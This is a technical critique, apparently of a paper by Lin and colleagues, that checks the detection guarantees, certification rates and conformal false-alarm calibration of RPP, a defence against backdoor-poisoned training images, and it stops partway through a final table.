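From the same lower bound, Lin and colleagues derive Corollary 5.2, which states that the trigger of a backdoor attack satisfies

‖δ‖ ≤ σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p̄)).

In the example, this limit is 3.97. Deriving the limit requires the lower bound on the score, p − Φ(Φ⁻¹(p̄) + ‖δ‖/σ), to be positive. The printed proof contains "0 <" in front of this expression without justification.

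For a trigger with a norm of 5, the lower bound on the score in the example is 0.99 − 0.9996, or about −0.01. Scores can't be negative, so the shift inequality no longer rules out any score. A trigger with this norm can still exist, because an attacker can add a pattern of any size. The model with the small target region is still a counterexample at this norm.

Lin and colleagues regard the limit as harmless. They argue that p approaches 1 and p̄ approaches 0 once a backdoor is successful, so that the limit becomes practically infinite. But p̄ also appears in R, and reducing it raises R by exactly as much as it raises the upper limit. The distance between the two is

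σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p − ζ)),

which doesn't depend on p̄ at all. In the example it is 1.10. If the threshold falls to 0.001 while p remains at 0.99, the claimed range of guaranteed detection shrinks to triggers with norms between about 3.94 and 3.97. Only a value of p very close to 1 would widen it much.

### A condition that does suffice

A valid guarantee needs an upper bound on the score. Lin and colleagues do not state this bound, but it follows from the definition in a few lines.

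Take one noisy copy of the triggered image, and let v be the probability that the model gives to the target class on this copy. On the triggered image without noise, that probability is p. All the other classes together therefore have a probability of 1 − p before the noise and 1 − v after it. No single one of them can change by more than the larger of these two numbers, and neither can the target class. The largest change in any class is therefore at most (1 − p) + (1 − v). Averaging over the noise turns v into π, which gives

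S(x + δ) ≤ (1 − p) + (1 − π).

If the right-hand side is at or below the threshold and RPP uses the exact score, RPP is certain to flag the sample. This condition depends on how confident the model is in the target class on the triggered image, both with and without noise. It does not include the size of the trigger.

Together with the lower bound from the second step of the original proof, this confines the score to a narrow range:

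p − π ≤ S(x + δ) ≤ (1 − p) + (1 − π).

The two ends are 2(1 − p) apart, or 0.02 for p = 0.99, so the score is close to 1 − π when the model is confident about the triggered image. In the example, RPP is certain to detect the sample if π is at least 0.91 and certain to miss it if π is below 0.89.

The threshold determines how strict the condition is. Lin and colleagues report thresholds of around 0.5 for balanced data and around 0.001 when the largest class is 200 times the size of the smallest.

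- At a threshold of 0.5 and with p = 0.99, a trigger robustness of 0.51 is enough. The target class needs only slightly more than half of the probability under noise.
- At a threshold of 0.001, p = 0.99 already exceeds the allowance tenfold, so the condition cannot hold. With p = 0.9999, π would have to be at least 0.9991.

A sharper inequality would not make the second case much easier, because the lower bound shows that RPP must miss any sample with p − π above 0.001. A backdoor could keep the model predicting the target class under noise 99% of the time and still leave p − π above 0.001.

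Measurements on CIFAR-10 suggest that ordinary backdoors are not that robust. At this level of imbalance, the model still assigned 97.5% of triggered images to the target class under noise with σ = 1. If its average probability for that class was similar, the average score would be about 25 times the threshold. Some images could still score much lower, so this average does not determine the TPR.

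#### Why size cannot easily come back in

One could try to restore trigger size to the guarantee by using the shift inequality to prove that π is high. For that, the inequality needs a starting point around the clean image. If b is a lower bound on the noise-averaged probability of the target class there, then π is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) − ‖δ‖/σ). With p = 0.99 and a threshold of 0.10, detection is then certain if

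‖δ‖ ≤ σ · (Φ⁻¹(b) − 1.34).

This condition is valid and, like CBD's, sets an upper limit on the trigger's size. But the right-hand side is positive only if b is greater than 0.91. The model would have to give the attacker's class an average probability of more than 91% on noisy copies of the clean image, without the trigger. This is unrealistic for most images. CBD avoids this problem by starting from a robust trigger instead.

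#### Three noisy copies are not an average

The guarantee above concerns the exact score, but RPP estimates the score from three noisy copies. Suppose the model always gives one class a probability of 1. Each copy then contributes either 0 or 1, so the estimated score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. At a threshold of 0.10, RPP flags the sample only if all three copies keep the target class. If each copy keeps it with probability π = 0.91, the exact score is 0.09 and detection should be certain, but the probability that all three keep it is only 0.91³, or about 75%.

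The error can also favour detection. At a threshold of 0.001, a sample with π = 0.975 has an exact score of 0.025, so RPP would miss it using the exact score. But all three copies keep the target class 93% of the time, and RPP then flags the sample. Real networks give less extreme probabilities, so these figures only illustrate the effect. They show that TPR can be high with three copies even when almost no sample satisfies the condition.

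The sufficient condition gives a defender no additional test, since anyone who can measure p and π for a sample can also measure its score. It is more useful to researchers who plant backdoors themselves, because they could report what share of their poisoned samples satisfy it. At a threshold of 0.5, the measurement requires few noisy copies. If the model outputs a single class, five copies that all keep the target class show with 95% confidence that π is at least 0.54. At a threshold of 0.001, showing that π is at least 0.999 with the same confidence requires about 3,000 copies, all keeping the target class.

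### The certification algorithm

Lin and colleagues give a procedure for certifying a single sample in Algorithm 2 of the appendix. It takes an image x and a trigger δ, and computes p by running the model on x + δ. It uses the conformal threshold as ζ and estimates p̄ from noisy copies of x. If the trigger's norm lies between R and the upper limit from Corollary 5.2, the algorithm reports that detection is guaranteed.

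A defender can't run this procedure because it requires both the clean image and the trigger, and the defender has only the training sample, which may already contain a trigger. As with CBD's condition, researchers could still use the certificate to measure how many of their own attacks the guarantee covers.

The estimate of p̄ is a more serious problem. The theorem requires an upper bound on the probability of the target class around the clean image, but Algorithm 2 counts how often the most common class appears among the noisy copies. For a clean stop sign, that class may well be "stop" rather than the attacker's "speed limit". The most common class appears at least as often as the target class, so the result is still an upper bound on the target class's probability, but it can be extremely loose.

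The algorithm then converts the count into a 95% upper confidence bound. With three noisy copies, that bound is high for every possible count. The table uses the standard exact bound for a binomial proportion and the running example's values (σ = 1, p = 0.99, threshold 0.10).

| Copies in the counted class, out of 3 | 95% upper bound, used as p̄ | Trigger norms declared certain to be detected |
|---|---|---|
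| 0 | 0.63 | 0.89 to 1.99 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.12 to 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.98 | up to 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 | none |

The algorithm should count how many noisy copies are classified as the target class. The first row, where that count is zero, can occur only if it does so, because the most common class always appears at least once. Even then, a count of zero out of three is compatible with a true probability of up to 0.63. The last row covers every image whose three noisy copies agree. For such an image, p̄ is 1, both ends of the range are minus infinity, and the algorithm does not certify any trigger.

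Poor measurement also makes R smaller, which makes the supposed guarantee easier to obtain for a small trigger. If the algorithm counted the target class and found it in none of 1,024 noisy copies, the number Xiang and colleagues used, the upper bound on p̄ would be about 0.003 and R would rise from 0.89 to 3.98.

A trigger with a norm of 1 shows the contradiction. With three copies of an image, the algorithm certifies that the trigger will be detected, but with 1,024 copies of the same image, the shift inequality shows that π is at most 0.04 and the score at least 0.95, so RPP must miss the sample. This calculation holds with the same 95% confidence as the bound on p̄. In a sound certificate, taking fewer samples makes a guarantee harder to obtain, as Cohen and colleagues found with their certified radius.

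### The reported certification rates

Lin and colleagues announce "provable within-domain detectability guarantees" in their abstract, and the experiments include a section on certification performance. The rates they give there, at a significance level of 0.05 and across all levels of imbalance, are high:

| Dataset | Reported certification rate |
|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.8% to 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.4% to 99.9% |
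| TinyImageNet | 99.3% to 100% |
| ImageNet10 | 84.5% to 96.7% |

These are ordinary TPRs. Lin and colleagues take them from a figure showing the shares of poisoned and clean samples that RPP flagged using scores estimated from three noisy copies of each sample. They don't separately report how many samples met the condition of Theorem 5.1. Algorithm 2 would be unlikely to produce rates this high with three copies, since it certifies no image whose noisy copies agree.

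These experiments are linked to the theorem by the size of the triggers, which all had a norm of at least 0.8. That cut-off was the same for every dataset and level of imbalance, but R varies with the noise level, the threshold and the individual image. On SVHN, where σ was 0.6, a trigger with a norm of 0.8 and p = 0.99 reaches R at a threshold of 0.5 only if p̄ is at least 9%. At a threshold of 0.001, p̄ would have to be at least 83%. Many of the triggers could therefore have norms below R, especially when the classes are very unequal in size.

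Xiang and colleagues report certified and empirical rates separately. The equivalent certified rate for RPP would be the share of poisoned samples for which (1 − p) + (1 − π) is at or below the threshold. Lin and colleagues do not report p and π for individual samples, so readers cannot calculate that rate from their results.

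## How the calibration set fixes the threshold and the false-alarm rate

RPP takes its threshold from the low end of the scores of n trusted clean images, which gives it a guarantee about the false-positive rate (FPR). This guarantee is more secure than the one about detection because it concerns only clean samples, so it needs no assumptions about the trigger or the shape of the network's decision regions. But Lin and colleagues state it incorrectly. They understate the method's false-alarm rate in Theorem 5.3, and in Theorem 5.4 they claim that a result holds for every calibration set when it holds only on average.

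### The rank argument

Statisticians call the method split conformal calibration, "split" because the threshold comes from data not used to train the model. Suppose the n calibration scores and the score of one new clean sample are exchangeable, meaning their joint distribution is the same in any order. If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores.

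If the threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, the new score is at or below it exactly when it is among the k lowest of all n + 1. The probability that RPP flags a clean sample is therefore

k/(n + 1).

With a single calibration score and k = 1, the formula gives 1/2, which is correct for two scores in random order. It holds for any network, noise level and distribution of scores, but it requires exchangeability, which can fail when the trusted images differ from the clean images in the training set.

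In most conformal methods, a high score marks a sample as unusual, so the threshold is near the top of the calibration scores. RPP sets it near the bottom because a trigger keeps the prediction steady under noise. A threshold at the top would give the same FPR, but it would flag the images whose predictions shift most under noise, few of which would be poisoned.

For a target FPR of α, the defender would ideally set k to α(n + 1), but this is often not a whole number. With n = 100 and α = 0.05, it is 5.05. Lin and colleagues round up to k = 6, which gives an FPR of 6/101, or 5.94%. Rounding down to k = 5 gives 4.95%, which is under the 5% target.

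The rounding up probably comes from the usual upper-tail rule, where rounding up is cautious. That rule sets the threshold at the 96th-smallest of 100 scores, which leaves five of the 101 ranks above it. The equivalent lower-tail threshold is the fifth-smallest score, not the sixth.

A difference of one rank matters little at α = 0.05 but more at stricter levels. With 100 calibration images and α = 0.001, rounding up gives k = 1 and an FPR of 0.99%, about ten times the target. Rounding down gives k = 0, so RPP would flag nothing, which is correct because 100 clean images are too few to set such a strict threshold.

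Tied scores can raise the FPR. Suppose the preliminary model is so confident that 30% of clean images score exactly 0. The sixth-smallest of 100 calibration scores is then almost certainly 0 as well, and RPP flags all of those images because it flags scores at or below the threshold. Flagging only scores strictly below the threshold would keep the FPR at or under k/(n + 1) regardless of ties, but it would flag nothing in this example. Exact ties are probably rare when a network outputs probabilities to many decimal places.

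### Theorem 5.3

Theorem 5.3 gives 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) as a lower bound on the probability that a clean sample scores at or above the threshold. For n = 100 and α = 0.05, this bound is 96.0%, but the exact probability is 95/101, or 94.1%, when no scores are tied. The false-alarm rate is therefore 5.9%, above the 4.0% maximum that the theorem implies.

The proof contains two errors, each of about one rank. It first gives the probability that a new clean score is at or above the k-th smallest calibration score as (n + 2 − k)/(n + 1). For k = 1 this equals 1, which would mean that no new clean sample could score below the lowest calibration score. The numerator should be n + 1 − k. The proof then ignores the rounding, as if k were 5.05 instead of 6.

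With both errors corrected, the probability is always more than 1 − α − 1/(n + 1), or 94.0% in the example. The printed bound therefore needs a minus sign where it has a plus, but the threshold doesn't change.

### The guarantee for the calibration set in hand

By Theorem 5.4, the FPR given the calibration scores is at most α + 1/(n + 1), or 5.99% in the example. Conditioning on those scores makes this a claim about one particular calibration set. The rank argument does not support that claim, because its probability of 5.94% is an average over all the calibration sets the defender might have drawn.

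Once the defender has drawn a calibration set, the threshold is fixed, and the FPR is the share of all clean images that score at or below it. If the 100 calibration images happen to be unusually sensitive to noise, their sixth-lowest score will be high, and RPP will flag too many clean images for as long as it uses that score as the threshold.

How much the FPR varies between calibration sets follows from a classical result, which assumes that the scores are independent draws from one distribution without ties. For each of the n calibration scores, some share of clean images scores at or below it. These shares behave like independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and the FPR is the k-th smallest of them. Its distribution is therefore Beta(k, n + 1 − k), as Vladimir Vovk showed for conformal methods in 2012. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues,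 2021) applies this result to the FPR of outlier detectors. The usual conformal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out. The upper tail gives the probability that a calibration set produces an FPR far above the mean.

For RPP with n = 100 and α = 0.05, the FPR follows a Beta(6, 95) distribution across calibration sets. It is above 5% for about 62% of sets and above the supposed limit of 5.99% for about 44%. The FPR is above 10.2% for one set in twenty and below 2.6% for another one in twenty.

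The proof of Theorem 5.4 sets the FPR for a given calibration set equal to k/(n + 1), which is only the average across calibration sets. A few lines later, Lin and colleagues contradict this step by giving the correct Beta distribution for the same FPR. From that distribution, they correctly conclude that the probability that the FPR exceeds α by any fixed margin approaches zero as n grows, but this limit gives little reassurance at n = 100.

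The table shows how the spread shrinks with more calibration images at α = 0.05. The last two columns give a more conservative threshold, which keeps the FPR at or below 5% for at least 95% of calibration sets.

| n | RPP's k | Average FPR | FPR exceeded by 1 set in 20 | Cautious k | Average FPR with cautious k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5.9% | 10.2% | 2 | 2.0% |
| 400 | 21 | 5.2% | 7.2% | 13 | 3.2% |
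| 1,000 | 51 | 5.1% | 6.3% | 39 | 3.9% |

A defender can also choose the desired confidence first and use the inverse of the Beta distribution to find how many calibration samples are needed, as *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) does for a different application. An FPR of at most 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 clean images if the threshold is the lowest of their scores. A cautious threshold may cause RPP to miss more poisoned samples, and this effect is greatest when n is small.

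Lin and colleagues argue for small calibration sets because clean data are hard to obtain, and they found that reducing n from 1,000 to 100 left the true-positive rate (TPR) nearly unchanged. If most poisoned samples score far below the threshold, a small change in the threshold will not change the TPR much. It can still change the false-positive rate (FPR) substantially, because clean scores are spread around the threshold.

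Lin and colleagues report FPRs above 20% in several experiments, but a rate that high should occur for only about one calibration set in 50,000. Those rates must have a cause other than an unlucky calibration set, and a failure of exchangeability is the obvious candidate.

#### A check on CIFAR-10

Lin and colleagues tested Theorem 5.4 on CIFAR-10. From a pool of 1,000 clean images, they drew n at random for calibration and measured the FPR on the rest, repeating this 300 times for each setting. For n = 100 and α = 0.05, they report 0.95-quantiles of the FPR between 4.0% and 5.5% across five levels of class imbalance. Since these are all below 6.0%, they conclude the bound holds.

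These figures are hard to reconcile with the stated rule. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) explains that an error rate measured on a finite test set follows a beta-binomial distribution, which adds the test set's sampling error to the Beta distribution. The 0.95-quantile in this experiment should be a little over 10%.

Even the average over random splits of one pool should be 5.94%, and ties could only raise it. The reported values look more like averages than 0.95-quantiles, although 4.0% is too low even for an average over 300 splits. The experiment therefore does not support the theorem's claim about individual calibration sets.

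### Why three noisy copies are enough for this guarantee

The false-alarm guarantee holds even though each score is estimated from only J = 3 noisy copies. RPP also scores the calibration images from three copies, with fresh noise for each image, so the estimated scores are exchangeable whenever the images are. The rank argument therefore applies directly to the estimates, however rough they are.

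Estimating the score from only three noisy copies does make detection worse. If a model again always gives one class a probability of 1, and clean images keep their class under noise 60% of the time, their exact score is 0.4, well above that of a robustly triggered image. But for 22% of these clean images (0.6³), all three copies keep the class, so the estimated score is 0 and no poisoned sample can score lower. With ten copies, only 0.6% of the clean images would have an estimated score of 0.

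A small J therefore mixes clean images among the steadiest samples, which lowers the threshold. The FPR can stay at its intended level while the TPR falls.

The defender has to use the same J for calibration and training samples. Suppose someone used many copies of each calibration sample in the example, because there are only 100 of them, but three copies of each training sample. The threshold would be close to 0.4. About 65% of the clean training images would score 0 or 1/3, and RPP would flag them all.

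### What a 5% false-alarm rate means for 50,000 images

When few samples are poisoned, most flagged samples are clean. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a poisoning rate of 0.3% means 150 poisoned images. At an FPR of 5%, RPP flags about 2,490 clean images, so fewer than 6% of the flagged images are poisoned even if RPP finds all 150.

Calibration limits the chance that RPP flags a clean sample. The chance that a flagged sample is clean also depends on how much of the dataset is poisoned, and in this example RPP flags about 17 clean images for every poisoned one. Lin and colleagues confuse these two probabilities when they write that a sample scoring at or below the threshold is poisoned "with high probability".

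A lower threshold helps, but the size of the calibration set limits how low it can go. With n = 100, the strictest threshold is the smallest calibration score, which gives an average FPR of 0.99%. At that rate, RPP flags about 490 clean images and at most 150 poisoned ones, so at most 23% of the flagged images are poisoned. For half of them to be poisoned, the FPR would have to be about 0.3%, which requires more than 330 calibration images even if RPP catches every poisoned sample.

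A defender with plenty of clean data can delete the flagged images, but one who reviews them by hand or stops buying from their suppliers will mostly be dealing with false alarms.

The number of false alarms is also hard to predict, because all the samples share one threshold. With RPP's k = 6, the average is about 2,960, but the number ranges from about 1,300 to 5,100 over the middle 90% of calibration sets. If false alarms were independent, it would nearly always be within a hundred or so of the average. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between any two clean samples is 1/(n + 2), which is below 1% here, but across 50,000 samples these small correlations add up to a much wider spread.

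### Limiting the share of false flags

A defender who cares about the share of flags that are wrong can try to control it directly. The usual tool starts from a conformal p-value for each inspected sample. For a sample with score s, it is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below s)/(n + 1).

A small p-value means that few clean images are as steady as the image being tested. A clean sample has a p-value of t or less with probability at most t. Flagging every sample with a p-value of at most α is equivalent to the earlier threshold rule if k is rounded down and only scores strictly below the threshold are flagged.

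The false discovery rate is the expected share of clean samples among those flagged. This share counts as zero when no samples are flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, is designed to keep the rate at or below α among m inspected samples.

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most αr/m.
3. Flag the r samples with the smallest p-values, or none if there is no such r.

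A cut-off of t produces at most about tm false alarms on average. If t is at most αr/m, this average is at most about αr, which is a share α of the r flags.

Because all the p-values depend on the same calibration set, this reasoning needs a proof. Bates and colleagues give one for when the clean samples are independent of each other and of the calibration data. A calibration set that makes one sample's p-value small tends to make the others small too, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid under this kind of positive dependence. The guarantee again holds on average over calibration sets.

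A defender who only wants to know whether a dataset contains any poison could use Fisher's combination test, which adds up the logarithms of all the p-values. Bates and colleagues show that for large samples, the test's false-alarm rate rises from a nominal 5% to 20.5% when there are three times as many inspected samples as calibration samples, and approaches 50% as that ratio grows. With 50,000 images and n = 100, the ratio is 500, so the uncorrected test would flag a clean dataset almost half the time. Bates and colleagues also derive a correction.

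#### How many clean images it takes

Suppose the defender applies Benjamini–Hochberg to the 50,000 images with α = 0.1, accepting that a tenth of the flags may be wrong. With n = 100, no p-value can be smaller than 1/101, so Step 2 requires 1/101 ≤ 0.1 · r/50,000, which means r must be at least 4,951. Deng and Fu (2026) note in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* that, in general, the procedure flags either no samples or at least m/((n + 1)α) of them.

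Even if every poisoned image scores lower than every clean one, only about 644 images have the smallest p-value (the 150 poisoned ones and, on average, 494 clean ones). This is far fewer than the 4,951 needed, so the procedure almost always flags nothing. The next table repeats the calculation for larger calibration sets, still with perfect separation.

| n | Flags needed at the smallest p-value | Images with that p-value, on average | Result |
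|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,951 | 644 | almost always no flags |
| 1,000 | 500 | 200 | almost always no flags |
| 3,000 | 167 | 167 | flags in about 37% of calibration sets |
| 3,333 | 150 | 165 | always flags all 150 poisoned images |

This agrees with a rule of thumb in *Semi-supervised multiple testing* (Mary and Roquain, 2021). The clean sample should contain about m/(αk) images, where k is the number of outliers one could detect if the distribution of clean scores were known exactly. Here that is 50,000/(0.1 × 150), or about 3,300. In practice, clean and poisoned scores overlap, so fewer than 150 poisoned images would be detectable and the defender would need more clean images.

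The required calibration set shrinks as the attacker poisons more images. If 10% of the images were poisoned and perfectly separated from the clean ones, a calibration set of 100 would be just large enough. Controlling the false discovery rate therefore requires the most calibration data when the poisoning rate is low, as a careful attacker would prefer.

Randomisation can break ties between p-values, but it adds no information about which images are poisoned. With n = 100, 644 images share the lowest p-value, 1/101, and randomisation can replace each of these with a random number between 0 and 1/101. Deng and Fu prove that Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate if the random numbers are independent, and that this can produce flags where the ordinary p-values produce none. But choosing among the 644 this way is the same as picking at random, which gives a poisoned image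 23% of the time, far below the intended 90%.

The defender also cannot assign the smallest random numbers to the images with the lowest RPP scores. Deng and Fu give a two-test example in which this kind of ordering makes a p-value invalid and breaks the limit on false discoveries. They conclude that randomisation is not in general a substitute for a larger calibration set.

A guarantee for the particular calibration set being used requires even more clean images. Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With n = 1,000, one of their adjustments raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046. At that rate, flagging the 150 perfectly separated images at α = 0.1 would take roughly 15,000 trusted clean images, nearly a third of the number of images to inspect.

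## When calibration samples and inspected samples differ

With 100 calibration images and α = 0.05, RPP's false-positive rate (FPR) should average 5.9% over calibration sets. Lin and colleagues report rates of up to 29.6% on CIFAR-10 and 31.2% on TinyImageNet in their main experiments with the BadNets attack. With other network designs, the rate reached 36.6%. An unlucky calibration set cannot plausibly explain rates this high, especially since they are averages over several runs.

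Unless many scores were tied, the calibration images must have differed from the clean images Lin and colleagues used to measure the FPR. The two groups may have had different class proportions, or the preliminary model may have trained on only one group. The published results give some evidence about both explanations but do not show how much each contributes.

### Different class proportions

In the most unequal version of CIFAR-10, the largest class is 200 times the size of each of the other nine (ρ = 200). If the largest class keeps all its 5,000 images, the others have 25 each. A model trained on such data tends to favour the large class, so it may predict that class when noise obscures an image. Noise would then change the predictions for clean images from the small classes but not for those from the large class.

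A balanced calibration set of 100 contains only ten images from the large class. Suppose these ten are steadier under noise than the other 90, so they have the ten lowest scores. The sixth-lowest score belongs to one of them, and on average 6/11 of the large class's clean images, or 55%, score at or below it. The large class makes up 95.7% of the training set, so RPP would flag about 52% of the clean training images. Real scores overlap more between classes than this example assumes, but class proportions could clearly produce an FPR of 30%.

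Lin and colleagues describe their calibration set in two ways. In the experimental set-up, it is a balanced set of 100 images. In the description of the method, the defender stores a small balanced set and resamples it to match the class proportions of the suspect data. Resampling adds no new images, so a set resampled from 100 stored images for ρ = 200 consists mostly of copies of the same ten. The sixth-lowest score is then usually the lowest of those ten scores, and the average FPR is still between 9% and 10%.

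Appendix C.10 reports BadNets experiments repeated with calibration images drawn in the same class proportions as the training set. The table compares the ranges of the false positive rate across all levels of imbalance.

| Dataset | FPR in the main experiments | FPR with matched class proportions |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 1.2% to 23.9% | 2.9% to 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.9% to 29.6% | 3.0% to 12.4% |
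| TinyImageNet | 2.0% to 31.2% | 1.7% to 4.7% |
| ImageNet10 | 11.6% to 24.6% | 7.3% to 13.7% |

The highest rates fall by roughly half or more, as expected if class proportions were a major cause. Lin and colleagues conclude that balancing the calibration set makes no difference to detection. But on TinyImageNet the true-positive rate (TPR) was at least 99.3% in the main experiments and only 85.7% with matched calibration at ρ = 100. Some of the high TPR in the main experiments may therefore have come from a threshold that was too high.

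Other results in the same paper don't fit this explanation. Lin and colleagues also ran ten attacks on CIFAR-10 with both kinds of calibration set, and the average FPR hardly changed. It was 13.0% in the main comparison and 12.4% with matched proportions at ρ = 200, and 13.2% and 12.6% at ρ = 100. Perhaps the main comparison already used a resampled calibration set, which would make the two experiments nearly the same. Otherwise, class proportions had little effect on the FPR for these attacks.

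Class proportions also have a limited effect when the imbalance is mild. At ρ = 2, the largest of ten classes makes up 18.2% of the training set and 10% of a balanced calibration set. Any group of images, including those that score at or below the threshold, can therefore be at most 1.82 times as common in the training set as in a balanced collection. Unequal proportions can thus raise the average FPR from 5.9% to at most 10.8%. But some reported rates on CIFAR-10 at ρ = 2 are higher than this, including 24.3% and 24.6% with two other network designs and 24.7% for Sleeper Agent, an attack that keeps the correct labels on its poisoned images.

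With equal classes (ρ = 1), class proportions cannot raise the FPR. Even with matched calibration, the FPR for the ten attacks ranged from 3.2% to 19.6% and averaged 9.1%. If the images were exchangeable, the choice of attack would not matter, because the rank argument holds for any model the poisoned data might produce. Something other than class proportions must have raised the FPR in at least some experiments.

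### Images the model has already seen

In split conformal calibration, the calibration and test samples are normally both new to the model. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that the scores of calibration and clean test samples must be generated symmetrically, so that no sample has a privileged role. RPP breaks this symmetry because its preliminary model trains on the samples it will later score, including the clean ones, but not on the calibration images.

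Networks can memorise their training images, giving each one's label a probability close to 1 even when the image is unusual. If they stay that confident when noise is added, their predictions will change less on clean training images than on calibration images, and RPP will flag too many of the clean training images. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a moderate downward shift of one standard deviation in the training images' scores would raise the FPR from 5.9% to about 29%.

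Memorisation could also have the opposite effect. Suppose the noise is so strong that the model assigns every noisy copy to one default class. If a memorised image from another class starts with a probability of 0.99 for its own label, its prediction changes by about 0.99. The model might be less sure about a calibration image, giving 0.6 to its label and 0.4 to the default class, so that prediction changes by only 0.6. Because the memorised image's prediction shifts more, RPP is less likely to flag it.

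The only evidence on how the FPR changes during training comes from an experiment with BadNets on CIFAR-10, in which Lin and colleagues saved the preliminary model after 20, 50 and 100 epochs (passes through the training data). Longer training gives a model more opportunity to memorise, but with classes of equal size the FPR fell from 9.8% to 6.3% and then 4.5%. At ρ = 200 it rose slightly, from 14.4% to 15.4%. These figures give little sign that memorisation raised the FPR, but they can rule this out only if the clean images used to measure the FPR were training images.

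#### Which images did they use?

Lin and colleagues do not say whether the clean samples used to compute the FPRs in their main experiments came from the training set or the test set. They made the training sets imbalanced but left the test sets balanced, so the possible explanations depend on which set the samples came from.

| Clean images used to measure the FPR | Balanced calibration set | Calibration set matched to the training set |
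|---|---|---|
| Unequal training set | Class proportions and memorisation can both matter | Only memorisation can matter |
| Balanced test set | Neither can matter | Only class proportions can matter |

If they used test images and a balanced calibration set, neither explanation would account for an FPR of 29.6%. Their algorithm inspects the training set, which suggests that they used training images, but some results are puzzling either way. With matched calibration on handwritten digits, the FPR was only 0.5% at ρ = 10. Fewer than one calibration set in 40,000 should give an FPR that low. The low FPR would make sense if most calibration images came from a steady majority class and the FPR was measured on balanced test images. But then the FPR should be even lower at ρ = 200, where the reported rate was 6.7%.

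In Appendix C.18, Lin and colleagues tested their bound on the FPR with calibration and test images drawn at random from the same pool of clean images, which made the two sets exchangeable. At α = 0.05, the reported rates stayed at or below 5.5%, however unequal the training classes were. The experiment therefore tests the calibration rule under ideal conditions, but does not show that it controls false alarms on the training set.

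A better check would measure the FPR separately on clean training images and on held-out clean images with the same class proportions. Any difference between the two would be due to memorisation. *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026), a particle physics study whose calibration and test data were recorded weeks apart, similarly tests the assumption of exchangeability by measuring the FPR on clean test data. It also reports the TPR at a threshold that gives exactly 1% false positives on those data, so that a detector cannot look better just because its threshold is too lenient.

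#### Making the scores comparable

A defender can remove the effect of memorisation by never scoring an image with a model that trained on it.

1. Split the suspect data at random into two halves.
2. Train a model on one half, and use it to score the other half and the calibration images.
3. Set a threshold from those calibration scores and apply it to the half that the model has just scored.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

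Each model scores only images it was not trained on, so the rank argument applies again if the class proportions also match. The two models need separate thresholds because their scores may differ, but both can use the same calibration images.

The drawback is that each model is trained on only half of the poisoned samples. In the ρ = 200 version of CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of 0.3% means about 16 poisoned images, or eight per half, and a model may not learn the trigger from eight examples. Splitting the data into ten parts and training on nine at a time would give each model about 14. Lin and colleagues needed 9.64 minutes to train one model on the full CIFAR-10 dataset with a single graphics card, so training ten models on nine-tenths of the data each would take about an hour and a half.

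The defender could also take the calibration images from the suspect data itself, an option Lin and colleagues do not discuss. The defender would choose 100 training images at random, have someone check that they are clean, and leave them in the training set. The model would have the same opportunity to memorise these images as other clean training images, and the class proportions of the two groups would match on average. This makes the clean scores exchangeable without extra training. But the checker may overlook a faint trigger, which would leave poisoned images in the calibration set.

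### One threshold for all classes

Even perfect exchangeability guarantees only the overall FPR, and the rates for individual classes can differ widely. At ρ = 200, each of the nine small classes holds 0.48% of the data, and together they hold 4.3%. RPP could flag every clean image in all nine classes and still have an overall FPR of 4.3% if it flagged none from the large class. Flagging ten of the 25 images in one small class, or 40% of them, would raise the overall FPR by only about 0.2 percentage points.

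The opposite pattern may be more common. If predictions are steadiest on clean images from the large class, most false alarms will come from that class, where losing a few images matters less. But when the model mistakes small-class images for the large class, its predictions on them may also be steady, so RPP could flag them too. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that an unrepresentative calibration set may produce uneven errors, especially for underrepresented groups, but a representative set would not prevent the problem. They do not report the FPR for each class.

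A defender can instead use class-conditional calibration, which sets a separate threshold for each class by comparing each inspected image only with calibration images that have the same label. An average FPR of 5% requires at least 19 calibration images per class, because setting the threshold at the lowest of 19 scores gives an average FPR of 1/20. With ten images per class, as in a balanced set of 100, even the lowest score gives an average FPR of 9.1%.

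If the defender draws calibration images at random from data with ρ = 200, they need about 4,000 images to get an average of 19 from each small class. To be 95% sure of getting at least 19 from all nine small classes, they need about 6,700. A random set of 100 images has a 62% chance of containing none from a given small class.

Choosing images by class requires far fewer images, 19 for each of ten classes, or 190 in total. But 19 trusted images are nearly as many as the 25 in a small class's entire training set. The 5% FPR is also still only an average over calibration sets, and with 19 images, one set in twenty gives its class an FPR above 14.6%.

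The defender could also set a single threshold for the nine small classes combined. About 440 randomly drawn images would contain 19 from these classes on average. The large class would then not affect the small classes' threshold, but error rates could still differ among the nine.

Using a separate threshold for each class may also make poisoned samples harder to detect. In most of Lin and colleagues' experiments, the attacker relabels images from small classes as the large class. RPP would then compare these poisoned images with clean images from the large class, whose predictions may be very steady under noise. The threshold for that class could be lower than the pooled threshold from a balanced calibration set, so more poisoned images could score above it and be missed.

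### Poisoned images in the calibration set

In RPP's threat model the attacker has no access to the calibration set, but a few poisoned images could still get in by accident, particularly if the defender takes calibration images from the suspect data.

Suppose that c of the 100 calibration images are poisoned and that every poisoned image scores lower than every clean one. RPP's threshold is the sixth-lowest score. If c is less than 6, the threshold is still a clean image's score, so RPP catches all the other poisoned samples and raises fewer false alarms than before. If c is 6 or more, the threshold is the sixth-lowest poisoned score, and RPP flags another poisoned sample with probability 6/(c + 1), by the rank argument.

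| Poisoned calibration images | Average FPR | Share of other poisoned samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% | 100% |
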